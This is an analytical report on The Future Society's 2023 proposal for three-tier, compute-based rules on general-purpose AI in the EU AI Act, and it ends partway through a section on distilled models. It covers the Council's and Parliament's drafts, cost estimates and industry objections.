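# "Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown": The Future Society's 2023 proposal for tiered rules on general-purpose AI

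## Why general-purpose AI did not fit the EU's draft AI law

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* is a blueprint for regulating general-purpose AI in the European Union. It appeared on 27 September 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It proposed that the Act sort general-purpose AI into three tiers, with heavier duties on the more capable ones. The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on AI policy and convenes the Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference on AI and the rule of law. By its own account, it had researched the governance of general-purpose AI for two years before compiling the results in the blueprint. The named team members are Nicolas (Nick) Moës and Frank Ryan.

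The AI Act began as a law about products with known uses. The 2021 draft by the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do and put the heavy duties on a list of sensitive uses. General-purpose AI can do many distinct tasks, so it has no single use to sort by.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system. A *model* is the trained core of an AI product, a large set of numerical values, fixed by training on data, that turns an input into an output. A *system* is the product that people use, which combines a model with an interface, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on a language model. A *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* can competently do many distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A *provider* is the company or body that develops a model or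 system and puts it on the market, for payment or for free. A *downstream provider* builds a product on someone else's model. For example, a software firm might pay for access to a language model and sell a legal-research tool that runs on it.

### A law organised by use

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, it promised to impose burdens "only when an AI system is likely to pose high risks" to safety or fundamental rights. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) sets out the four categories that follow from this approach. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and puts most of its requirements on high-risk uses. It requires some transparency for limited-risk uses and imposes no specific obligations on the rest.

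An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed a safety assessment by an outside body under existing product law. Or it could fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives immigration, critical infrastructure and education as examples of the areas covered. The Commission could later add systems to the list, but only if they were intended for one of the eight areas already on it.

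Both routes depended on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider states for the system in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose also shaped the provider's duties. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system had to estimate the risks that arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, but it did not have to test the system beyond what the intended purpose required. Under Article 10, the training data had to suit the setting in which people would use the system. The provider also had to write technical documentation, make the system accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements, before putting it on the market.

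This approach works well enough for a tool with one purpose. Boine and Rolnick trace the design to the kind of software that dominated public debate in the late 2010s. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It was mainly a statistical regression on about half a dozen variables. Anyone who knows what COMPAS is for can work out whom it might harm, which groups' error rates to compare and which officials need training in its limits.

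### One model, poems and job applications

A language model, by contrast, can both draft a poem and screen job applicants. The draft law lists screening applicants as a high-risk use but would place almost no duties on a system that only wrote poems. The model is identical in both cases, and its developer may have stated no purpose for it beyond handling text.

Suppose a recruitment firm buys access to the model and sells a product that ranks CVs. Under the draft, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and owes the full set of duties, including the Article 10 duty to examine the training data for possible biases and gaps. The firm did not collect that data and has probably never seen it. The developer has the data and could examine it, but the draft put no comparable duty on the developer. The closest it came was in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the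 binding articles of an EU law. The recital said that suppliers of components, including pre-trained models, should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers who use them.

If no recruitment firm is involved and a manager pastes a pile of CVs into a general chatbot to ask for the best five, nobody has put a recruitment system on the market. The draft required providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for high-risk systems, and a chatbot with no stated high-risk purpose did not count as one. The applicants face much the same risk as they would with the firm involved, but have less legal protection.

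The Commission could have foreseen this. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, had no intended purpose and came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. They attribute the omission to path dependence, since the Commission had chosen sector and intended use as its tests of risk in a February 2020 White Paper and kept to them.

Their account dates policymakers' recognition of the gap too late. They write that it came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Gstrein and colleagues likewise describe legislators as surprised by its popularity in 2023. ChatGPT made the gap politically urgent, but the member states were already working on it in the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The Council's presidency rotates between countries every six months. In November 2021, Slovenia's presidency added an article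 on general-purpose AI to its compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). France's presidency followed with a definition and requirements, which national officials discussed on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

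### The Council's Article 4b

The Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text before an EU law can pass. They usually settle that text in a *trilogue*, a closed negotiation with the Commission, after the members of each have approved a position. The Council had its position on the AI Act by 6 December 2022. The Parliament approved its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. This allowed the trilogue to begin, as the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) noted.

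The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) addressed the problem in a short new title. National ambassadors had unanimously backed the wording on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT appeared. Article 4b covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Wherever the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, the provider of a general-purpose system was to read its *possible* high-risk use instead. The language model in the example would therefore be covered because somebody could build a recruitment tool on it, even if the developer released a pre-trained model and left the final adaptation to others.

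The developer would then have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. It would assess its own compliance, without an outside body, and keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. It would also have to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. This would help the recruitment firm, which could not see the training data, more than a recital about cooperation did.

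The Council left the adapted requirements to implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the control of the member states. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to produce them. The Council explained that governments would keep the final say and that the rules could follow an impact assessment. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, called it inappropriate to leave so central a question to the EU's administration, given what was at stake for companies. The complaint is reasonable even though Bitkom had an interest in it, because a developer who read Article 4b in 2023 could learn that it would have duties but not how demanding they would be.

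Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". That condition is hard to apply to a model that can do almost anything with text. On a strict reading, almost no developer of a capable chatbot would qualify, because every one of them has reason to expect that someone will use it to assess job applicants. A loose reading would let a provider avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

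Article 4b was also very broad. The Council's definition covered systems for speech recognition, translation and pattern detection as well as large language models, and the test of possible high-risk use did not distinguish a modest translation tool from the most capable model on the market. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the Act's risk-based approach and would cut Europe off from useful systems, and it asked for an impact assessment first. BusinessEurope was right that the rules departed from the Commission's design, but keeping to that design would not have helped the recruitment firm or the job applicants.

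### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament's amendments shifted the duties to the model itself. They defined a *foundation model* as one that is "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Article 28b set requirements for these models in the law itself, so they did not depend on further action by the Commission. The requirements applied whether or not anyone planned a high-risk use.

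The accompanying recital lists what the Parliament wanted. Providers of foundation models would have to:

- assess and mitigate possible risks through design, testing and analysis;
- govern their training data, including an assessment of biases;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- comply with environmental standards;
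- prepare the documentation that downstream providers need for their own compliance.

Providers of models that generate content also had a duty of transparency, so that people would know a machine had produced the content. If a provider offered its model only as an online service, it had to keep cooperating with downstream providers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them what they needed to comply on their own.

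Gstrein and colleagues, drawing on Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, describe this as a view of the whole value chain. A bias that enters during training is easiest to find and correct at that stage, before the model is used in hundreds of products. In the example, the developer would have to look for bias against groups of applicants even if it had never considered that the model might be used for recruitment. Both the recruitment firm and the manager with the chatbot would benefit.

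The Parliament set the same duties for every foundation model, whatever its size. It excluded simpler pre-trained models that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks, but a university group with a modest language model still had the same duties as a company with the most powerful model in the world. The Parliament's general exemption for free and open-source components did not help the university group, because it expressly left out foundation models. Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" gave regulators some room to ask less of a small provider, but no provider could tell in advance how much less. It was also unclear exactly which models counted as foundation models, because the Parliament gave no figure for "broad data" or "at scale".

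The uniform list could also be too weak for the strongest models. The Parliament conceded in its recitals that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still under development. It therefore relied largely on companies' internal assessments, with independent evaluators as one of several possible measures. That may be sensible for a mid-sized model that behaves like many others, but it leaves much to the developer's judgement for a model at the frontier, where unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear.

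### Neither text had a scale

The Council's and the Parliament's positions were closer than their legal form suggests. A later presidency note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), observed that they addressed different parts of the value chain but seemed "motivated by the same concerns and objectives". Both institutions wanted developers to carry some of the burden that the 2021 draft had left to downstream providers, but neither had a way to grade general-purpose models by the risk they pose. The Council's test was whether a system could be put to a high-risk use, which is true of nearly every versatile system, while the Parliament applied the same duties to all foundation models.

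Tiered rules offered a way to combine the strengths of each position. The law itself could impose duties on models, as the Parliament wanted, with the heaviest duties falling on a few providers. That would answer part of the industry's complaint about proportionality and bring the rules for models closer to the Commission's original principle that burdens should rise with risk.

A tiered law needs a criterion for sorting models, and the Parliament's text already contained one candidate, *training compute*, which is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A thousand chips that each perform 10^14 operations a second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) perform 10^24 FLOP in total. The Parliament had defined "large training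 runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but it gave no number for the threshold, and its recitals on foundation models attached no extra duties to crossing it.

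## The Future Society's case for three tiers

The Future Society proposed using training compute to decide which general-purpose models should carry heavier duties than the rest, a question the Parliament's text had left open. The organisation made its case for compute last. It first had to show that general-purpose AI poses problems of its own and that the law should treat models separately from the products that companies build on them.

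Tiered rules were a fairly new idea in this debate. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas recalled that the idea was "virtually non-existent" when work on the AI Act began. The note, written in late 2023 for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group on global catastrophic risks, cites the blueprint and a July 2023 article by Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, as examples of the recent interest.

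### Problems that come with generality

The Future Society identified seven challenges that arise mostly in general-purpose and generative AI. Its public summary names only three of them: generalisation, misuse and the concentration of power.

*Generalisation* is a model's ability to handle tasks and inputs that were not part of its training. It makes a model useful, but it also means the developer cannot list in advance everything the model can do. People with harmful aims can also misuse a single model in many ways. Power becomes concentrated when only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models and thousands of other businesses depend on them.

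*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief published two months before the blueprint, groups the risks in a similar way, under unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Its examples of recent incidents include an AI-generated livestream full of transphobia and hate speech, and an experiment in which someone gave an AI agent the aim to "destroy humanity".

None of these problems depends on the purpose a developer states for its model, so the Commission's original way of sorting systems would tend to miss them.

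### Models and the systems built on them

A law needs to define what it covers, and the terms used for AI in 2023 were muddled. The Future Society reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions for its blueprint and found little agreement, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The definitions conflated foundation models, generative AI and general-purpose AI systems. Schwab and colleagues are not wholly independent of The Future Society, since one of the five, Caio Machado, works there.

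"Generative AI" and "general-purpose AI" describe different things. A program that only composes background music is generative but not general-purpose. A large language model is general-purpose even before anyone builds a product on it. A letter-writing assistant built on that model is a generative AI system, and the firm that sells it may have no access to the model's inner workings.

The Future Society thought it was important for proportionality to separate models from generative AI systems. Separate rules let each company answer for the part it controls. If everything generative carried the same duties, the letter-writing firm would have to evaluate a model it cannot inspect. Regulating only finished products would repeat the problem of the recruitment firm, which has to answer for training data it has never seen.

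### Three tiers and their providers

The Future Society proposed one tier for systems and two for models. Of the model tiers, Type-II covers cutting-edge models, and Type-I covers the other general-purpose models within the scheme. The provider counts date from September 2023.

| Tier | Duties | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Type-II GPAI models | The full set | About 10 |
| Type-I GPAI models | A subset of the full set | About 14, including 6 that also had Type-II models |
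| Generative AI systems | A smaller subset | More than 400 |

A Type-II provider has every duty that a Type-I provider has, plus others. The Future Society justified this by risk, arguing that Type-I models pose different and more severe challenges than generative AI systems, and that Type-II models pose different and more severe challenges than Type-I models.

The duties apply to individual models, so the same company can appear in two rows of the table. A company with a cutting-edge model and an older, weaker one would have to meet the full set of duties for the first and only the subset for the second. Six companies had models of both types, so there were about 18 distinct model providers (10 + 14 − 6). Four had only Type-II models, and eight had only Type-I models.

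Much of the case for proportionality rests on these numbers. More than 400 providers had generative systems on the market. At most 2.5% of them would have had the full set of duties, and at most 4.5% would have had duties specific to models. Hundreds of firms that build on other companies' models would have had only the lightest duties. The counts are approximate, and the public summary does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check how The Future Society sorted them.

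The public summary also omits the details a legislator would need most. It refers readers to a separate executive summary for the duties in each tier, and it gives no compute cut-off for either type of model. Readers cannot infer the cut-offs from the provider counts, because the counts do not show which models The Future Society placed above or below each cut-off.

The summary mentions additional measures on enforcement, open-source governance, combinations of GPAI models and the value chain, but does not describe them. All four affect whether tiers would work. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot easily withdraw it if a serious flaw appears later. Two modest models may be able to do things together that neither can do alone, and assessing each model separately would not reveal this. In the value chain, a downstream provider depends on information that only the model's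 developer has.

### Why compute stands in for generality

The Future Society sorted models into tiers by how general their capabilities are, which it said "predicts quite well" how risky a model is. A plausible reason is that the more tasks a model can do, the more ways there are to use or misuse it, and the smaller the share of those uses the developer can test. The public summary includes no data showing that generality predicts risk.

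Generality is also hard to measure. Bas noted that standard tests of knowledge and reasoning soon become too easy for new models, and that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on them. To get around this, the blueprint proposed tests of the ability to generalise across tasks. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Another was generality analysis, a statistical method meant to measure how general a system is separately from how capable it is. Bas judged that neither was ready for regulators to use and advised against adopting them for now.

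The Future Society therefore proposed using training compute as an approximation, which regulators would update over time until better metrics were available. It argued that developers already record this figure and can predict it, because computing is a major part of a model's cost. A company that plans to spend tens of millions of euros on a training run has to decide beforehand how many chips to use and for how long.

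Predictability matters because the most useful duties begin early. A developer that has to assess risks during training must know before it starts that the duty applies. A compute threshold lets the developer work out its tier from the compute it plans to use. The number of users or the harm caused would be closer to what the law is meant to address, but nobody knows either until the model is on the market.

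Bas explained how a regulator could check the figure. One method multiplies the number of passes the training data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. It is accurate, but it requires details of the model's design that the developer may not want to reveal. The other method requires only the hardware, the training time and the *utilisation rate*, which is the share of the chips' maximum speed that training achieves, usually between 30% and 40%. For example, a chip that can perform at most 3 × 10^14 operations a second performs 10^14 a second at a utilisation rate of one third.

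An auditor could compare the result with project budgets, usage logs and the size of the model and its training data. If a model performed surprisingly well for the compute its developer had declared, the auditor would have reason to investigate. The Parliament's draft already required providers to describe the computing power and training time behind a foundation model, so regulators would have received most of this information anyway.

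A threshold also needs a rule about which computing counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial training run, because developers often adjust a finished model many times and would otherwise have to recalculate after every adjustment.

The argument assumes that generality rises with compute and that risk rises with generality. Bas pointed to research that found a strong correlation between training compute and performance on tests. This supports using compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, but performance is not quite the same as generality, and neither is the same as risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk, but says it is still useful because it is relatively easy to measure.

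### The cost memo

Companies that accepted tiers in principle could still object to the cost of complying. The Future Society responded to this objection with a memo in December 2023, shortly before the final trilogue. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates how much the Parliament's Article 28b would add to the cost of a single model, and compares that with the total investment needed to build it. The Future Society chose Article 28b because it was the strictest version of the rules still under negotiation, and treated the estimate as an upper bound on what the AI Act could cost. The memo assumes tiers based on compute and covers models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, although the thresholds under discussion went as low as 10^21.

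The investment figures start from GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Future Society assumed that OpenAI needed 25,000 specialised chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. It added €124 million for other hardware, mostly networking equipment, €41.4 million for a year of labour and €1.9 million for energy, for a total of about €457 million. For larger and smaller models, it scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute and kept the labour cost the same, which gives €60.7 million for a model of 10^24 FLOP.

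For compliance, The Future Society counted three costs that it considered new. At 10^24 FLOP they are:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** The provider employs five extra people for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary that The Future Society found in a relevant job advertisement.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, their organisation charges a flat €30,000, and the provider's own staff spend a month supporting them. This comes to about €92,000. A 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation brings the expected cost to €101,162.
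- **Technical documentation and quality management, €360,000.** The figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated these costs for high-risk AI systems.

The three compliance items add up to €823,662. With the €60.7 million investment, the total is €61.5 million, of which compliance makes up 1.34%.

Compliance costs more for larger models, but it rises much more slowly than the cost of the models themselves. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the internal evaluation by a third. In its estimate for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the external evaluation takes three months and has a 90% chance of needing a repeat, while documentation costs stay the same. Compliance then costs about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion.

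The table sets these results beside a recalculation that leaves labour out of the investment.

| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Share of total | Share without labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 4.1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 0.51% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible. It recommended stricter binding rules for models of 10^24 FLOP than those under discussion in the trilogue, "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from figures it described elsewhere in the memo as "back-of-the-envelope calculations". It also conceded that any estimate had significant limitations, because no technical standards for Article 28b existed and data were scarce.

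### How well the estimate holds up

The Future Society made cautious assumptions about the cost of compliance. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level, and counted the evaluation team as an addition to the safety staff that large developers already employ. It also counted the full cost of a quality management system for every model, although a company that releases several models could presumably reuse most of the system.

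The Future Society was much less cautious about the investment. It used half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022 as the labour figure for models of every size. This hardly matters for the largest models, because hardware makes up most of the investment. But at 10^24 FLOP, labour accounts for €41.4 million of the €60.7 million. The 1.34% therefore applies to a developer that needs the same payroll as OpenAI did for GPT-4 to train a model about a twentieth the size. Without labour, the investment is €19.3 million for hardware and energy, and the share rises to about 4%.

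The memo also makes the investment look larger by counting the full purchase price of the chips. The Future Society did this because cloud companies often lack clusters big enough for the most advanced models. But its own scaling implies that a model of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,160 chips, a far smaller order for a cloud company than GPT-4's 25,000. The memo also ignores the chips' value after training, when a developer that bought them can use them for its next model.

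The estimate omits the cost of Article 28b's requirements to examine data for bias, build safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of copyrighted training material. The Future Society argued that several of the requirements matched what companies already did, which is fair for filtering harmful speech but less obvious for the copyright summary. The estimate includes the cost of a second evaluation after a failure, but not the cost of fixing the model or the revenue lost to a delayed release. It is therefore not a true upper bound, even though Article 28b was the strictest text available.

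### What a small developer would pay

Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported during the negotiations that the French developer Mistral AI had "loudly raised concerns" about the compliance burden. The cost memo does not model a company like Mistral, but its figures allow a rough calculation.

Suppose a developer has twenty staff who cost €200,000 each per year and trains a model using 10^24 FLOP. Compliance would cost roughly €824,000, about as much as four employees for a year, and most of it would fall due before the model had earned anything. That is about 3.4% of the developer's spending if it buys its chips at the memo's prices, or about 8.5% if it rents them for an assumed quarter of the purchase price. This is a serious expense for a small company, though probably not a prohibitive one if the company can already afford such a training run.

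The burden grows quickly below 10^24 FLOP, where The Future Society made no estimate. Extending its method to a model of 10^23 FLOP puts hardware and energy at only €1.9 million, but compliance still costs about €720,000 because half of that is the fixed charge for documentation and quality management. The share for the twenty-person developer that buys its chips rises to about 11%. Bas reached a similar judgement without a cost model, warning that a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover open-source models such as BLOOM, for which the strict duties under discussion would "probably be unaffordable".

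The cost memo supports tiers better than it supports the claim that compliance costs are negligible. In The Future Society's figures, investment grows about 33-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, while the cost of compliance grows only 1.7-fold. Uniform duties would therefore cost the developers with the smallest budgets the largest share of their investment. A Type-I provider subject to only some of the duties would pay less.

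## The case against tiers and compute thresholds

The cost memo answered the complaint that rules for models would be too expensive, but many opponents had more basic objections. Some thought the law should not regulate models at all. Others accepted tiers but thought training compute was the wrong way to sort models into them. Most were responding to the tiers that the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed in October 2023, not to The Future Society's proposal. Their objections still apply to the blueprint, because it too would reserve the heaviest duties for models above a compute threshold.

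### Regulate uses, not models

Google made the most detailed case in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, an October 2023 non-paper (an informal document for discussion). It argued that a system's safety and its effect on fundamental rights depend on what people use it for, so the law should cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. In the recruitment example, duties would begin only when the firm uses the model to rank CVs. Google also argued that lawmakers could not write proportionate duties because they had not identified the risk that the new tiers were supposed to reduce. For the most advanced models, it suggested that the Commission draw up a code of practice with industry and outside experts.

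Several industry associations took the same view. Bitkom and Numeum, the German and French digital associations, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023) that a risk "only arises in a specific use case". They considered it far too early to regulate models as such because most companies were still experimenting with the technology. DOT Europe, the association of large internet companies, objected in its *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023) to proxies that resembled the EU's criteria for very large online platforms, because they "do not capture output risks".

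The argument is consistent with the rest of the Act, and sorting by use does work for single-purpose tools such as COMPAS.

Some of this opposition was not fully independent. The *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) repeats parts of Google's non-paper almost word for word, including the claim that benchmark tests "establish the closest approximation of risk". The *Joint Association Letter on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) objected that "asymmetric" duties would target only selected vendors. That is true, but equal duties would be hardest on the developers with the smallest budgets.

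In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. They took the figure from a study for the Commission's 2021 draft. That draft placed no duties on models, so the figure reflects the cost of the use-based rules that the signatories wanted to keep.

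Firms that build on other companies' models had different interests from the developers of those models. The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 start-ups and smaller companies, has both kinds of firm as members. In its *Statement on the current debate about Foundation Model regulation* (2023), the association rejected compute tiers and wanted the Act to concentrate on applications. But it also warned that downstream firms would face legal liability they could not manage if developers did not document their models properly, so it supported a short list of minimum duties for developers. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also wanted requirements on foundation models.

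### Codes of conduct instead of binding duties

In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany came out against tiers in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They wrote that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles the G7 was developing.

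The mandatory part was a *model card*, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, which every developer of a foundation model would publish. The card might give the number of parameters (the numerical values set during training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period.

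The governments had good reasons for caution. The Parliament itself had conceded that methods for auditing foundation models were still under development, and a code is easier to revise than a law. Europe also had few developers of its own, and the governments wanted them to grow. Giving every developer the same basic duty would avoid disputes over where one tier ends and the next begins.

The proposal was weakest on what should happen after a developer finds a problem. A developer could publish poor red-teaming results, leave the model unchanged and still meet the transparency requirements. The governments also did not say how long the observation period would last, so nobody could tell when sanctions might become possible.

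### Whether a model has risks of its own

Both alternatives assume that risk comes from the use of a model. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell disputed this in open letters, which Marcus quotes at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. They argued that only a model's developer knows its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses. If the developer does not deal with a severe risk, firms further down the value chain usually cannot. They said fewer than 20 companies worldwide would need regulating, which is close to the blueprint's count of about 18 model providers.

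The Mozilla Foundation took a middle position. It argued that some risks arise from the context of use and others during development, and that start-ups should not have to fix flaws already present in the models they receive.

Mozilla's division is more convincing. Harm always involves some use, but the bias that a recruitment firm cannot find was already in the model when the firm bought access. Rules for high-risk uses are also a poor defence against deliberate misuse. They bind companies that sell recruitment tools or medical software, but a criminal who asks a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack will ignore them.

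Google's own non-paper supports the point. Arguing against counting users, Google wrote that "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities" drives risk. A model has such capabilities before anyone chooses a use for it.

### Other ways to sort models

Some critics accepted tiers but wanted to sort models by openness. The European AI Forum and three German AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, argued in the association's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models, largely because developers disclosed so little about them. They wanted the law to reward disclosure.

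Under their proposal, every developer would document its model and red-team it internally. A developer that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. A developer that kept its model closed would need a risk management system, red-teaming by outside testers before release, and regular checks by independent auditors afterwards.

Unlike a compute threshold, this test does not go out of date as technology improves, and it gives outside researchers something to examine. But openness does not make a dangerous model safe, and it leaves the developer with little control after release. *AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023), a position paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, argues instead that evaluations matter more for open models at the frontier, so open release should bring no exemption. The Forum also let developers withhold trade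 secrets and still count as open, which would make the category hard to police.

Bas wanted a top tier that would cover fewer models than a general rule for foundation models, but with stricter duties. It would start at 10^24 FLOP, which only seven models had passed by Bas's count. Developers of models in this tier would need independent evaluations, and would have to keep logs and plan for incidents after release. Stanford CRFM proposed two tiers as a compromise between the negotiators. Every commercial provider would publish basic information about its model, and stricter duties would begin once the model had a large effect on society. Possible measures of that effect included the number of paying customers, queries and high-risk systems built on the model.

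Experts still disagree about whether a model's reach is a better measure than compute. Google argued that a model with few users can do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. It also asked how anyone would count users when one model runs inside many products. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, considers user numbers easier to measure and harder to manipulate than compute. But user numbers can't determine which models are subject to duties that have to begin during training, when a model has no users.

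Another concern is that a narrow top tier would let most models escape any serious duty. Google argued against thresholds on this ground, warning that less powerful but unsafe models would fall outside the rules. Mozilla Foundation wanted a "robust baseline" for all developers, with possible waivers for small companies and non-profits that release open models. The concern proved justified in one respect. Meyers and colleagues point out that the final Act requires providers in its upper tier to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, but places no comparable duties on other model providers.

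### Whether compute tracks risk

The dispute over compute matters most for the blueprint because its tiers depend on compute. The European AI Forum made the strongest objection, denying any correlation between compute and capability. It also said that the compute figure relates to ordinary processors, not graphics chips. This is wrong, because AI training runs mainly on graphics chips and similar hardware, and a model's training compute includes their operations. Google accepted that larger models tend to be more capable but gave three reasons not to rely on compute.

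One objection was that two models can use the same compute and differ greatly in safety. Google imagined one developer that checks its data for bias and tests its model continuously, and another that does neither. The example is realistic, but it does not show that the threshold is in the wrong place, because a tier determines who has to take precautions. A threshold would require the careless developer to do what the careful one already does.

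Google's other two reasons were that better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, and that small models can perform surprisingly well, especially if they learn from larger ones. These two are more serious because they suggest a threshold could miss dangerous models altogether.

The Future Society had already described compute as a provisional measure in the blueprint, a month before Google's non-paper. According to Marcus, Bengio similarly argued in an email that an imperfect criterion was far better than no rules for foundation models. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, also defends compute as an "initial filter" that triggers further scrutiny.

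### Better algorithms

Updating the threshold is a reasonable answer to better algorithms. Suppose training became three times as efficient every year. After two years, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take only about 1.1 × 10^24, and a regulator could lower the threshold to match. Bas pointed out that regulators also have a reason to raise it, because as they learn more about existing models, they can worry less about those that have fallen behind the frontier.

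The need for updates is well established. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. The blueprint's public summary includes the principle of updating but gives no timetable.

Recent research suggests that better algorithms may erode compute thresholds less steadily than critics feared. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by removing individual improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested explained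 less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature explained less than another tenfold, so the total at small scale was below a hundredfold.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from developers switching from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

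This weakens Google's argument about algorithms. Much of the historical gain came from a one-time switch that developers made years ago. The largest gains also went to those with the most compute, not to small developers working below a threshold. The evidence is limited, however, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. A new design with a similar advantage could also quickly make a threshold obsolete.

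### Distilled models and reasoning models

Google's point about small models has become stronger. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance on many tasks using a fraction of the compute. Meyers and colleagues say this is common practice among developers of popular models and argue that the student probably inherits at least some of the teacher's risks.

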